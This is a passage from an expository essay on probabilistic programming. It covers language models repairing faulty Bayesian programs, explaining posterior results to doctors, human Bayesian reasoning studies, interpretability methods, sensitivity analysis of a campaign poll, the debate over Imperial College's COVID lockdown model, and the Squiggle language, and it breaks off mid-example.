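| Only that the model may be misspecified | 36% | 46% |
| Unit tests passed | 27% | 36% |
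| Unit tests passed, with a summary of the data | Not tested | 46% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian modeling | Not tested | 63% |
| A review by another language model | Not tested | 71% |
| Results of the statistical checks | 46% | 84% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 9 of 12 planted faults when it was told only that something might be wrong, but 3 when it was told that the unit tests had passed. It repaired all 12 when it was given the statistical results. GPT-5.1 repaired 4 with either message and 11 with the statistical results. The baseline message hinted at a fault, so the comparison is partly between a warning and a reassurance. But ordinary software testing would have given the same false reassurance in all of these cases.

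The statistical results did not help every language model. The 84% figure excludes the weakest ones, and GPT-4o-mini repaired 18% of its own faulty programs with these results, compared with 41% with the bare hint. A message that the data's spread is too large for the statistical model is useful only if the language model can identify distributions with a larger spread.

### What the checks miss

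A predictive check can detect misfit only in the statistics someone chose to compare. It can also miss an error when the predictions are too vague. Some of the faulty programs ignored real differences between groups and made up for it with a wide overall spread, and the checks passed about a fifth of these programs.

When a model is hard to fit, a modeler may not be able to tell a bad model from a good model with a bad approximation. Xu and colleagues left out mixture models and small Bayesian neural networks because the sampler failed even on the correct programs, and those failures would have counted as false alarms. The 2% false-alarm rate therefore applies to simple models that are easy to fit.

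Two programs can also make identical predictions but represent different causes. If towns with more clinics report more illness, one program might model clinics as detecting more cases, while another might model illness as leading to more clinics. Both could fit the records equally well but would support opposite decisions about closing a clinic.

The hardest errors to detect involve hypotheses that nobody included. Posterior probabilities add up to one over the possibilities in the program, so if an analyst compares two Poisson models of the clinic's calls, one may get a probability of 0.99 although neither fits. A predictive check would expose that failure, because the missing hypothesis affects the spread of the counts. Such a check would not reveal that coaching hours are missing from the eight-schools model. School A's 28 points are only about 1.4 standard deviations above what the fitted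 model predicts for it, which is unremarkable among eight schools. No statistic calculated from the eight estimates and their standard errors could show whether a longer course explains the high figure. Somebody would have to suspect that the hours matter and collect the data.

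## Explaining a result to the people who must use it

A doctor who reads that a patient has flu with probability 0.89 might ask which symptoms led to that figure, what effect a drug would have, or whether the patient would be coughing even without flu. A probabilistic program can answer all three questions, but its answers to the last two rest on causal assumptions that the patient records cannot confirm.

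### Questions for a small diagnosis model

This program, with invented numbers, describes the patients at a clinic:

```
flu     = sample(coin_flip(0.1))
allergy = sample(coin_flip(0.2))
fever   = sample(coin_flip(0.9 if flu, otherwise 0.1))
flu_cough     = flu and sample(coin_flip(0.8))
allergy_cough = allergy and sample(coin_flip(0.5))
cough = flu_cough or allergy_cough
```

Flu makes 80% of its sufferers cough, an allergy makes half of them cough, and nothing else causes a cough. The model is small enough to enumerate. Out of 10,000 patients, it expects:

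| | All patients | With a cough | With a cough and a fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu only | 800 | 640 | 576 |
| Allergy only | 1,800 | 900 | 90 |
| Both | 200 | 180 | 162 |
| Neither | 7,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,720 | 828 |

The last column gives the probable causes for a patient with a cough and a fever. Of the 828 patients with both symptoms, 738 have flu and 252 have an allergy, so the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.30. They add up to more than one because some patients have both conditions. For a larger model, the software would count posterior draws instead of patients.

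The doctor can see how much each symptom matters by removing it and recomputing the probability of flu, which is 820/1,720, or 0.48, without the fever and 0.50 without the cough. The contributions are simpler to express as odds. The odds of flu start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 9 for the fever and 8.2 for the cough gives 8.2 to 1. The order of the symptoms makes no difference, because in the program they are independent given whether the patient has flu.

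The allergy's probability can't be broken down this way. A fever alone leaves it at 0.20, but in a patient with a cough, a fever lowers it from 0.63 to 0.30, because the fever makes flu more likely and flu would explain the cough. Statisticians call this explaining away, and *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), a study of tools for intelligence analysts, lists it among the patterns that people find surprisingly hard. A display that gave each symptom one fixed score for each disease would therefore misstate the allergy's probability.

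Past patients can also affect the conclusion if the program learned its probabilities from them. Suppose the 0.1 chance of a fever without flu came from 18 earlier patients, one of whom had a fever. With a flat prior, the estimate is 2/20. Dropping the patient with the fever changes it to 1/19 and raises the current patient's probability of flu from 0.89 to 0.94. Dropping any one of the other 17 leaves that probability at 0.89. Software can measure this influence by refitting the model without a record, or approximate it by reweighting the posterior draws it already has.

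### Interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose another patient with a cough took a fever-preventing drug before anyone measured her temperature. To represent the drug, the doctor replaces the `fever` line with `fever = false` and does not treat the missing fever as evidence. The probability of flu stays at 0.48. If she had not taken the drug and the thermometer showed no fever, the probability would be 0.09. The value of `fever` is the same in both cases, but it is evidence about flu only when the patient is untreated.

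This calculation assumes that the program's lines run from cause to effect. Another author could draw `fever` first, with probability 0.18, and then draw `flu` with probability 0.5 if there is a fever and 0.012 if there isn't. That program generates patients in the same proportions and passes the same predictive checks. But replacing its `fever` line would cut the rate of flu from 10% to 1.2%, as if a fever drug cured flu. The doctor also has to assume that the drug affects nothing else in the model. In a larger model, a hidden common cause of two variables could make one seem to affect the other.

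A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to a particular patient, such as whether the patient with the cough and the fever would still be coughing if she had not caught flu. The program infers all its random choices from what happened, changes `flu` to false, and reruns the lines that depend on it while keeping the other choices. She would still cough if `allergy_cough` is true, which it is for 180 of the 828 patients, so the probability is 0.22. For a random patient without flu, the probability of a cough is 0.10. Hers is higher because her cough is evidence that she may have an allergy that makes her cough.

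Counterfactuals need the strongest assumptions. Suppose half of all patients recover within a week if they take a certain drug, and half recover without it. In one program the drug does nothing, while in another it cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and delays recovery for everyone else. Both programs fit every possible trial, since no patient can both take the drug and not take it. For someone who took the drug and recovered, the probability that they would have recovered without it is 1 in the first program and 0 in the second. A doctor who sees only that number will not know that the program's author determined it by choosing a mechanism.

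### Accurate explanations and ones people can follow

Each of these answers accurately reflects the model because it comes from the model's own probabilities. Larger models involve many more steps, so a readable explanation usually has to leave some out. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) breaks a calculation into short verbal arguments, such as that one finding is evidence for another. The combined arguments only approximate the exact answer, so the paper measures the difference on two standard medical networks, using 200 random sets of evidence for each.

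A simple explanation can also give people too much confidence. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* showed physicians several ways to explain an AI system that advises on ventilator settings. The physicians unanimously rejected the version that summarized the system as rules. One wrote "False security", and the group worried that less experienced staff would learn rules that nobody had validated.

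Conversely, an accurate explanation can leave people unable to reach a conclusion. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) gave 20 people four explanations of the same network, which described a homicide case. Thirteen could not reach any conclusion from an explanation arranged in levels of detail. Twelve reached a conclusion without doubts from an explanation that told the evidence as a story, though the researchers had taken the case from the paper that introduced the story method. They recorded whether people felt they understood, but did not test whether they were right.

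### How well people understand Bayesian results

Psychologists have tested Bayesian reasoning for decades, often with a problem about breast cancer screening. One percent of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. People must work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is 7.8%. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report that about 4% of people solve such problems when they get the numbers as percentages.

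More people get the answer right when the problem uses counts instead of percentages. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* restates the problem for 10,000 women, of whom 80 with cancer and 950 without it test positive, so 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer. On average, about 24% of people succeed with counts. The share who answered correctly rose from 7% to 45% among medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, and from 20% to 39% among managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*. Adding a diagram helps further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% were right with percentages in plain text, 42% with counts in plain text and 60% with counts in a tree diagram. Many of those who still fail turn the counts back into probabilities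 before calculating, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018).

The participants in these experiments had to do the calculation themselves, whereas the doctor's software supplies the 0.89. Still, their errors suggest that few users would notice a wrong figure or see why cancer can be unlikely even after a positive test. A table of counts, like the one for the clinic, is an easy way to help.

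Software for building the models helps too. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020), 59 members of the public worked through three long reasoning problems. Those who built Bayesian networks with a program called BARD earned 48% of the marks on the explicit questions, while those who wrote in a blank document earned 20%. The BARD group also had up to 3.5 hours of training, compared with 1.5 hours for the others, which may explain part of the difference. *Individuals vs. BARD* tested 256 people and found that teams with the software outscored individuals without it by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of teamwork.

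Making a picture interactive is less reliable. *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (Mosca, Ottley and Chang, 2021) reports two online experiments with grids of icons that showed who was ill and who had tested positive. Checkboxes, dragging and other controls never significantly improved accuracy. Letting people hover over parts of the picture made those with high spatial ability less accurate.

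### How well people read the programs

There is far less research on people reading probabilistic programs. In *Usability of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, a 2019 discussion paper, Blackwell, Kohn and colleagues wrote that the field had paid very little attention to the psychology of its users. They pointed out that even experts often have to read a model with the inference algorithm in mind. They said database users need languages with guaranteed accuracy, because such users are unlikely to know the mathematics for diagnosing a failed approximation. They also suggested bringing the languages to spreadsheet users and to doctors, who would have to understand a result well enough to defend it to patients.

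Three controlled experiments on reading or repairing such programs had 60 participants in total. The earliest, *A Live, Multiple-Representation Probabilistic Programming Environment For Novices* (2016), gave 16 people either a plain text editor or one that also drew the program as a network, with a live distribution for each variable. People using the visual editor described and debugged programs faster. Blackwell and colleagues report that these people were also more likely to describe how the variables depended on each other than to paraphrase the code.

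In 2020, a team in Glasgow took this idea further with IPME, a tool that turns a program and its posterior draws into an interactive graph in which each node shows a variable's distribution. If the user drags a box over part of one distribution, the tool keeps only the draws inside the box and updates the other distributions. With the eight-schools model, a user could select small values of `tau` and see the eight effects move closer together. Selecting a range conditions on it but does not represent an intervention. A user who selected "no fever" in the clinic model would see the probability of flu fall, and might wrongly conclude that a fever drug treats flu.

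The team published IPME without a user study, but later tested a related display. In *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?*, Taka, Stein and Williamson (2022) asked 26 people 19 multiple-choice questions about three models, such as which parameters affected a predicted temperature. Half could select ranges and half saw static plots. Selecting ranges helped most with an unfamiliar model and with one question about a hierarchical structure. On another question about that structure, selecting ranges made people more confident but not more accurate. The participants saw plots of the prior but no code, so the study tested whether they could work out a model's structure from plots.

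The most discouraging figures come from experienced users. Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito (2025), in *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging*, recruited 18 students, researchers and practitioners who knew probabilistic programming. Each had up to 30 minutes to repair each of three faulty PyMC programs, using any resources they liked. They did the first without the new debugger and the other two with it:

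| Program | Faults fixed without the debugger | Faults fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 67% | 92% |
| Signal detection | 6% | 69% |
| Eight schools | 6% | 75% |

The 6% for the eight schools program means that one of the six people who started with it fixed one fault. The program used the centered form and had other faults in its sampling settings. The debugger was well suited to this program because it warned users about the funnel and suggested replacement code. Participants also had more practice by the time they used the debugger. Even so, the low scores without it show that a readable model helps little when the problem is in the computation.

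None of these experiments tested whether decision-makers who receive a probabilistic program catch more bad conclusions than those who receive a neural network. Studies of clinicians using other AI systems suggest caution about explanations of any kind. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a recommendation did not significantly improve trust, satisfaction or understanding. *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* tested explanations that point to influential past patients, and 7 of 10 participants found them confusing or misleading. A clear output may matter more. The developers in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) expected clinicians to demand formal explanations of a system that assesses infants, but a graph of its predictions for every five seconds was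 enough to gain their trust, though they may have trusted the system without understanding it.

A probabilistic program produces a posterior, which shows how uncertain a result is, provided the model is right. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants complained that they were not told how uncertain a diagnosis was, and said they would not use the explanations in practice for that reason.

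### What researchers can explain in a neural network

A user can explain the clinic program's answer in terms of flu and allergies because the program's author included them in the model. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel, 2018) contrasts this with a neural network's hidden layers, whose automatically learned features take considerable reverse engineering to explain in real-world terms. Researchers now have much better tools for this reverse engineering.

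One of the most detailed methods for explaining a neural network's output is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described in 2025. Researchers train extra components, called transcoders, to imitate part of each layer using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then substitute the transcoders for the parts they imitate and use this replacement model to draw a graph for a given prompt. The graph links the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidate next words, and a number on each link shows how much one contributes to the next. In a network that sorted patients by their notes, such a graph might show a "high temperature" feature contributing to the answer "flu". *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026)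 uses these graphs to study individual steps of a language model's written reasoning.

The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original network, so researchers have to test the graph against the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, does this by switching off one feature at a time in the original network and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. A graph can be consistent with the replacement model and still fail this test.

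A related method looks for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce some behavior. *MechRL* (2026) tests circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, by feeding in a normal sentence and overwriting all the signals outside the circuit with signals from an altered sentence. The score is

faithfulness = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(everything cut)

where KL measures how far the next-word predictions have moved from those of the intact network. If the divergence is 0.5 with the circuit and 2 with every connection cut, the score is 0.75. A perfect circuit scores 1.

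A circuit that explains one set of sentences may not explain similar ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses sentences like "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Ann". One method's circuit for sentences with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences, and −0.62 on sentences with three. An explanation that names a circuit therefore needs to specify which inputs it covers. The text of a probabilistic program applies to every input, although its inference algorithm may work well on only some of them.

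Neural networks are easy to experiment on because researchers can turn off any feature and rerun the network with everything else unchanged. Turning off a "fever" feature shows how the network's diagnosis would change, but not what a fever drug would do to the patient. The clinic program can be used to predict the drug's effect because its author specified which variables cause which, and a doctor who knows better can object. Both kinds of explanation also depend on accurate labels, whether the program's author chose them or a researcher added them to the network later.

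Another approach is to write a readable network from the start. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model write every weight of small networks in code, without training. The model revised the code after each test score, and a separate agent checked that the changes were interpretable. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the weights, every run on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The smallest perfect networks had a median of only 166 weights. The network for the greatest common divisor repeats a block of three units 1,000 times to carry out Euclid's method of subtracting the smaller number from the larger.

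Ordinary language was harder for the networks. They did better than always giving the most common answer on three of four language tasks, but not on the fourth, recognizing paraphrases. The best network for judging whether a review is positive has 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses praise after a word like "not". A reader can follow that rule and easily think of sentences that would defeat it.

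Mehta and colleagues also tested readability directly. An agent described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were perfectly accurate, but this proves little, because the language model could solve those tasks without a description. Their size is better evidence, since they had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals on average, compared with about 2,000 times as many for networks built without the description. The rebuilt language networks lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The test used another session of a language model as the reader, so it doesn't show whether a doctor could follow the same descriptions.

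## Opening the assumptions to dispute

Most of the experiments on understanding tested people one at a time. A program with visible assumptions might be more useful to a group that disagrees, because each person can change the line they object to, rerun the program and show the others how the result changes. Suppose two advisers to the leading candidate both think the poll program's 0.58 chance of winning is too high, but for different reasons.

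### Turning objections into numbers

The first adviser thinks the candidate is unpopular and was lucky in this poll. Turning such an opinion into a prior is called prior elicitation. Most people can't name a distribution that matches their opinion, so an interviewer asks for ranges instead. The adviser's best guess for the true vote share is 40%, with an even chance that it lies between 35% and 45%. Beta(20, 30) fits these answers. The interviewer then points out that this prior gives the candidate only an 8% chance of winning before the poll, and that it carries as much information as an earlier poll of 48 voters in which 19 chose the candidate. The adviser can revise the prior if either implication seems wrong. A colleague might also reasonably ask where the adviser got that much information.

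Adding the real poll gives a posterior of Beta(71, 79). The chance of winning equals the probability of at most 70 heads in 149 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.26.

The second adviser has no quarrel with the flat prior but suspects that the pollster reaches too many of the candidate's supporters. The original program left no room for this, so the adviser adds an unknown:

```
vote_share = sample(uniform(0, 1))
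error = sample(normal(0.02, 0.03))
for each answer in the poll:
    observe(coin_flip(vote_share + error), answer)
return vote_share > 0.5
```

The new line adds the assumption that the poll overstates the candidate's support by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The poll now measures `vote_share + error`, which real code would also keep between 0 and 1. The posterior for this sum is still Beta(52, 50), with a mean of 0.510 and a standard deviation of 0.049. Subtracting the error lowers the mean to 0.490 and raises the standard deviation to √(0.049² + 0.03²) = 0.058. The chance that the vote share exceeds one half is then 0.43.

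Whether any of this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the campaign will hire extra canvassers if the chance of winning is below one half:

| Assumptions | Chance of winning | Hire? |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.58 | No |
| Beta(50, 50) prior | 0.56 | No |
| Polling error with mean 0, standard deviation 3 points | 0.57 | No |
| Polling error with mean 2, standard deviation 3 points | 0.43 | Yes |
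| Beta(20, 30) prior | 0.26 | Yes |
| Beta(20, 30) prior and the 2-point error | 0.15 | Yes |

This sensitivity analysis shows the campaign which assumptions to argue about. If the polling error has a mean of 2 points, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 6 points moves the answer only from 0.42 to 0.45. The mean matters much more, because the decision changes when it passes about 1 point. The second adviser's vague suspicion is now a question about that mean, which the pollster's record in past elections can help answer. The first adviser's objection depends on the best guess for the vote share. With a prior as strong as Beta(20, 30), the decision changes if that guess is below 48%.

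### Comparing and averaging the rivals

If the advisers can't agree on a prior, they can ask which one made the actual poll most probable. This is the marginal likelihood. If all three priors start with equal credibility, their marginal likelihoods also determine how much weight each gets in an average:

| Prior | Probability of exactly 51 votes in 100 | Weight | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
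| Flat | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Beta(20, 30) | 0.020 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.056 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The flat prior comes last because it spreads its probability evenly over all 101 possible results. The pessimist's prior gave this poll's result twice as much probability, even though it was centered 11 points too low. Marginal likelihood penalizes vague priors in this way, so anyone who uses it to compare models should check how much the weights depend on the width of each prior.

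The weighted average is 0.49, so the campaign would hire canvassers, although it shouldn't under either of the two priors that together have three-quarters of the weight. None of the three priors leads to 0.49, and readers who saw only the average wouldn't know that the priors lead to different decisions.

Marginal likelihood can't settle the second adviser's objection. With a flat prior on the vote share, all 101 results remain almost equally likely whether the pollster has a 2-point error or none, so both versions of the program score 0.010. The poll contains no information about its own bias (statisticians say the data do not identify the error), so whatever the program reports about the error comes from the prior. The same problem was central to a much more consequential argument in 2020.

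### A model of Europe's lockdowns

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), most of them at Imperial College London, used a Stan model to estimate how well 11 European countries' emergency measures against COVID-19 had worked. Their paper, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, appeared in *Nature* in June. The model's main unknown is R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1.

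Early testing missed most infections, so the model works backwards from deaths. Two equations connect them:

infections today = R today × Σ (infections s days ago × gₛ)

expected deaths today = fatality rate × Σ (infections s days ago × πₛ)

Here gₛ is the share of transmission that happens s days after a person becomes infected, and πₛ is the share of deaths that happen after s days. The team fixed these delays and the fatality rate using earlier studies. A third equation describes what the measures did:

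R = R₀ × exp(−a₁ − a₂ − … − b)

R₀ is a country's starting value. Each a is the effect of one measure in force, such as closing schools or banning public events, and is the same in every country. b is an extra effect that differs by country and applies only to the last measure that country introduced. R can change only on the day a measure begins.

Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown cut R by 81%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 87%. That would take a typical starting value of 3.8 down to about 0.7. They also estimated that the measures together had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May. They said they could not separate the effects of the other measures, which most countries had introduced in quick succession. They listed many of their assumptions and published the code, the data and the posterior draws.

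According to *The coronavirus response*, readers had accessed the paper 250,000 times by June, and the Belgian state reportedly used it in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

### What the critics did with the code

That December, a Swedish-led team published a critique in *Nature* based on running the original program. The team mainly criticized the term b. Sweden never imposed a lockdown, and the last measure on its list was a ban on public events. The program estimated that the ban had cut R by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries.

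Under the formula, both could be true. A 71% cut needs effects totalling about 1.24, because exp(−1.24) is 0.29. The shared effect of banning events accounts for roughly 0.02 of that, and Sweden's own term, b, for the rest. Without b, the model could not reproduce the fall in Swedish deaths.

The critics then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, and most of the estimated effect moved to whichever one they chose. This choice was a matter of judgment. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and Imperial's team had switched from the first date to the second between versions. Swedish high schools moved online while primary schools stayed open, which may or may not count as closing schools. In the other ten countries, lockdown was usually the last measure, so the critics suspected that its large estimated effect also came from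 being last. They accepted that the measures together had slowed the virus, but argued that it was impossible to tell from the deaths which measures were responsible.

Anyone who read the paper could have objected to b. Because the code was public, the critics could also measure the effect of b, and they found that one Spanish date in the code was three days earlier than in the paper's figure.

Flaxman and colleagues replied in the same issue. That month, Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), a group that included several of the same authors, published a longer defense, *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes*. They acknowledged that the measures were hard to separate and could not fully explain what happened in Sweden. They took a different approach, first estimating R for each day without using the dates of any measures, then looking for measures that matched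 its changes. Lockdown again had the largest effect, and adding data on people's movements made little difference. This version had no special term for the last measure, but it still had to separate measures that began within days of each other. They also stated a more modest conclusion, that lockdown and the other measures together had controlled the first wave.

### What later reanalyses found

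Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, fitted rival models to the same deaths. One was the *Nature* model. Another, which Imperial had built for the United States, ignores government measures and lets R vary with people's movements, as recorded by Google. Both reproduced the daily deaths about equally well to the eye, but they implied very different histories:

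| Country | R the day before lockdown (*Nature* model) | R at lockdown (*Nature* model) | R at lockdown (movement model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

In the movement model, R had already fallen below 1 in four of the ten countries by the time they locked down, so lockdown could not have turned their epidemics around. Belgium is a striking exception. In a third model, which included both movements and measures, lockdown had no clear effect in data up to early May but did have one when the data ran to July.

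Chin and colleagues preferred the movement model because it scored best on a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes flexibility (5,627, against 5,658 for the *Nature* model, where lower is better). Bhatt and colleagues had ranked the two explanations the other way, with movements alone doing far worse than government measures. However, they scored how well each explanation matched their estimates of R, while Chin and colleagues scored the fit to deaths. Chin and colleagues' movement model also includes a term that lets R drift from week to week for no stated reason. The *Nature* model has no such term, so the movement model's better score may not be due to the movement data.

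Lockdowns work partly by keeping people at home, so a model that holds movement constant removes part of the effect it is meant to measure.

Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, challenged the assumption that R changes only when a government acts. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021), he rebuilt the model for England and replaced the steps in R with a smooth curve. In the rebuilt model, fatal infections began to fall before lockdown instead of rising until the day before it.

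Wood's argument against steps is that R cannot stay constant during a lockdown that works. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people are infected, 90 of them at home with an R of 0.4 and 10 of them key workers with an R of 1. The average R is 0.46. The next round of infections is 36 people at home and 10 key workers, which raises the average to 0.53, and in the round after that it is 0.65. A model that requires one constant value has to compensate for this rise somewhere else. A smooth curve is also an assumption and might blur a sudden collapse into a gradual decline, but Wood tested for this and found that the timing held up.

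Wood, Wit and colleagues extended the analysis to ten countries in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2025). Infections peaked at the time of lockdown only in Belgium's first wave and Italy's second. In the other waves, they peaked earlier or fell without a full lockdown. A survey of when symptoms began in people with antibodies supported the early peak in England. Wood and colleagues conclude that lockdowns were mostly unnecessary for turning the waves around but probably made infections fall faster.

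After five years of argument, hardly anyone involved denies that reducing contact reduced infections. They still disagree about how much of the fall came from compulsory lockdown, earlier measures or voluntary caution, and the deaths from one spring cannot separate their effects. The post *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), on Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that the question needs a comparison. An order to stay at home may change little if people are already staying there. In the same post, Bhatt says that researchers need surveys of how people behaved.

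Wood and colleagues credit the Imperial group with publishing enough for others to replicate its model, and say that other models used to advise the British government were impractical to replicate. Imperial's model therefore drew more detailed criticism than less open ones, and this could discourage other modelers from publishing their code.

### Squiggle

Most disagreements don't justify a Stan model. Squiggle is a small language for quick estimates from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, or QURI, a nonprofit funded mainly by donors in the effective altruism movement. *Announcing Squiggle Early Access* describes it as "Guesstimate as a programming language", after the institute's spreadsheet for uncertain quantities. Here is an invented example, which estimates whether a charity should pay for a chat service:

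```
hours_saved = 1 to 4          // per person per month
value_of_hour = 30 to 60      // dollars
cost = 8                      // dollars per person per month
hours_saved * value_of_hour / cost
```

The expression `1 to 4` describes a skewed distribution with 90% of its probability between 1 and 4. The estimated benefit is about 11 times the cost, with a 90% interval of roughly 5 to 23. A colleague who thinks the service saves between 0.1 and 0.5 hours can change the first line. The typical benefit then falls to 1.2 times the cost, and the chance that the service doesn't pay for itself rises to 37%.

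*What is estimational programming* argues that such code is easier to audit than a spreadsheet, where a reader has to trace each formula from cell to cell. It compares one line of Squiggle with 15 lines of Python that do the same job. But QURI's documentation lists "Can't do Bayesian backwards inference" among Squiggle's weaknesses. Squiggle has no equivalent of "observe", so under a strict definition its programs are not probabilistic programs. It calculates what people's beliefs imply but doesn't update them with data. The campaign could use it to state its views on polling error, but not to learn from the poll.

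Users can publish estimates on the website Squiggle Hub and build on each other's. In an example from *Announcing Squiggle Hub*, one person estimates the value of several kinds of work on AI safety and biosecurity, and another imports those figures into a model for choosing donations. The second model changes whenever the first does. This makes it easy to see where two people's conclusions diverge, but several models could also agree because they all import the same guess.

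There is little evidence that any of this improves decisions. QURI's announcement reports that its own team found Squiggle very helpful and that a grant-making fund had begun to experiment with it, but it doesn't measure whether grants improved or people agreed more closely. In experiments with BARD, software for building Bayesian networks, people did find better answers to set problems, but those problems had known solutions and didn't require people with opposing views to resolve a disagreement. QURI has since stopped developing Squiggle. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, QURI's founder says that researchers still use the language, but doubts that it offers enough to support a large business, especially now that language models are much more powerful.

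### Disputes that a rerun cannot settle

Some people will object to what a model leaves out. The *Nature* model estimates deaths averted but not lost schooling or income, so nobody can use it alone to decide whether lockdown was worth it. One reply is to write down the missing part too, as Wood and colleagues do in a short calculation. They take 300,000 as a generous estimate of British lives saved, allow ten years of life for each, and put the cost of the measures at £1 trillion. That is about £330,000 for each year of life, compared with the £30,000 that Britain's health service normally treats as its limit for a new treatment. A critic can easily see that much of the £1 trillion might have been lost in an uncontrolled epidemic too. Even a corrected figure would persuade only people who accept that money and years of life belong on the same scale.

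Explicit models can also make people too confident. The 95% interval for the 3.1 million averted deaths runs from 2.8 to 3.5 million, but it covers only the uncertainty inside one model. Flaxman and colleagues call the scenario without measures illustrative, since people would have become more cautious anyway. Publishing results from several models side by side shows the uncertainty better, though the models may all share a mistake. Comparing predictions with what happened is a better test. Wood and colleagues cite a different Imperial study, which predicted about 35,000 deaths in Sweden's first wave with population-wide distancing but no full lockdown, while fewer than 6,000 people actually died.

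A drawback of sensitivity analysis is that it shows people which number to change to get the decision they want. An adviser who wants more canvassers and knows that the decision changes at 48% can sincerely report a best guess of 47%. Chin and colleagues accuse the Imperial team of something similar. They say that the team already had its movement model and data before the *Nature* paper came out, and that three countries missing from the paper were among those with the weakest results for lockdown. These facts are consistent with bias, but also with a team working quickly on a model it had started in March. Modelers can guard against suspicion of bias by registering their priors and data choices before they fit anything. They will still need to revise a model when it fails, but a public history of the code at least lets others see when they did. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical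 interventions on the number of new infections*, a later study in the same tradition, notes that many choices remain open in preparing the data, building the model and setting the priors.

The people who found the problems in the *Nature* model were specialists with access to a lot of computing power. Wood rewrote the fitting procedure because standard software took several hours for each run. Some of the relevant data, including data on infections caught in hospital, were not public. Publishing a program therefore opens it mainly to other experts. But people could check some of the decisive inputs without statistics. A Swedish parent, for example, could have said whether the schools were closed. Modelers could make more use of such knowledge by listing, in plain language, the judgments that affect the result and giving the result under each alternative.

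Finally, some people will refuse to put a single probability on an unknown, and they may be right. An adviser with no information about the pollster has little basis for choosing a mean error of 2 points over 0. The campaign can report a range instead, but across the assumptions in the first table that range runs from 0.15 to 0.58, which includes the threshold. It can be more useful to ask the adviser whether an average error of more than 1 point would be surprising. The adviser can answer that without supplying a distribution, and if the answer is no, the campaign knows that the poll alone can't justify saving the money.

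## Testing whether the variable names mean what they say

The second adviser's version of the poll program has a variable called `error`, which the campaign took to be the pollster's bias. In the program, the variable is only a difference of about 2 points between the poll and the final vote. That difference could equally come from supporters changing their minds before election day. Renaming the variable `late_swing` would leave the chance of winning at 0.43, but the campaign would then look for evidence about wavering voters instead of checking the pollster's record.

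### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that names like this one account for much of the apparent transparency of probabilistic models. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses a teaching example in the style of Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal networks. The season affects how often it rains and how often a sprinkler runs. Either can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk may be slippery. With invented numbers, the network becomes this program:

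```
spring    = sample(coin_flip(0.5))     // otherwise summer
rain      = sample(coin_flip(0.4 if spring, otherwise 0.1))
sprinkler = sample(coin_flip(0.1 if spring, otherwise 0.6))
wet       = rain or sprinkler
slippery  = sample(coin_flip(0.7 if wet, otherwise 0))
```

Here is the same program with meaningless names:

```
G1 = sample(coin_flip(0.5))
G2 = sample(coin_flip(0.4 if G1, otherwise 0.1))
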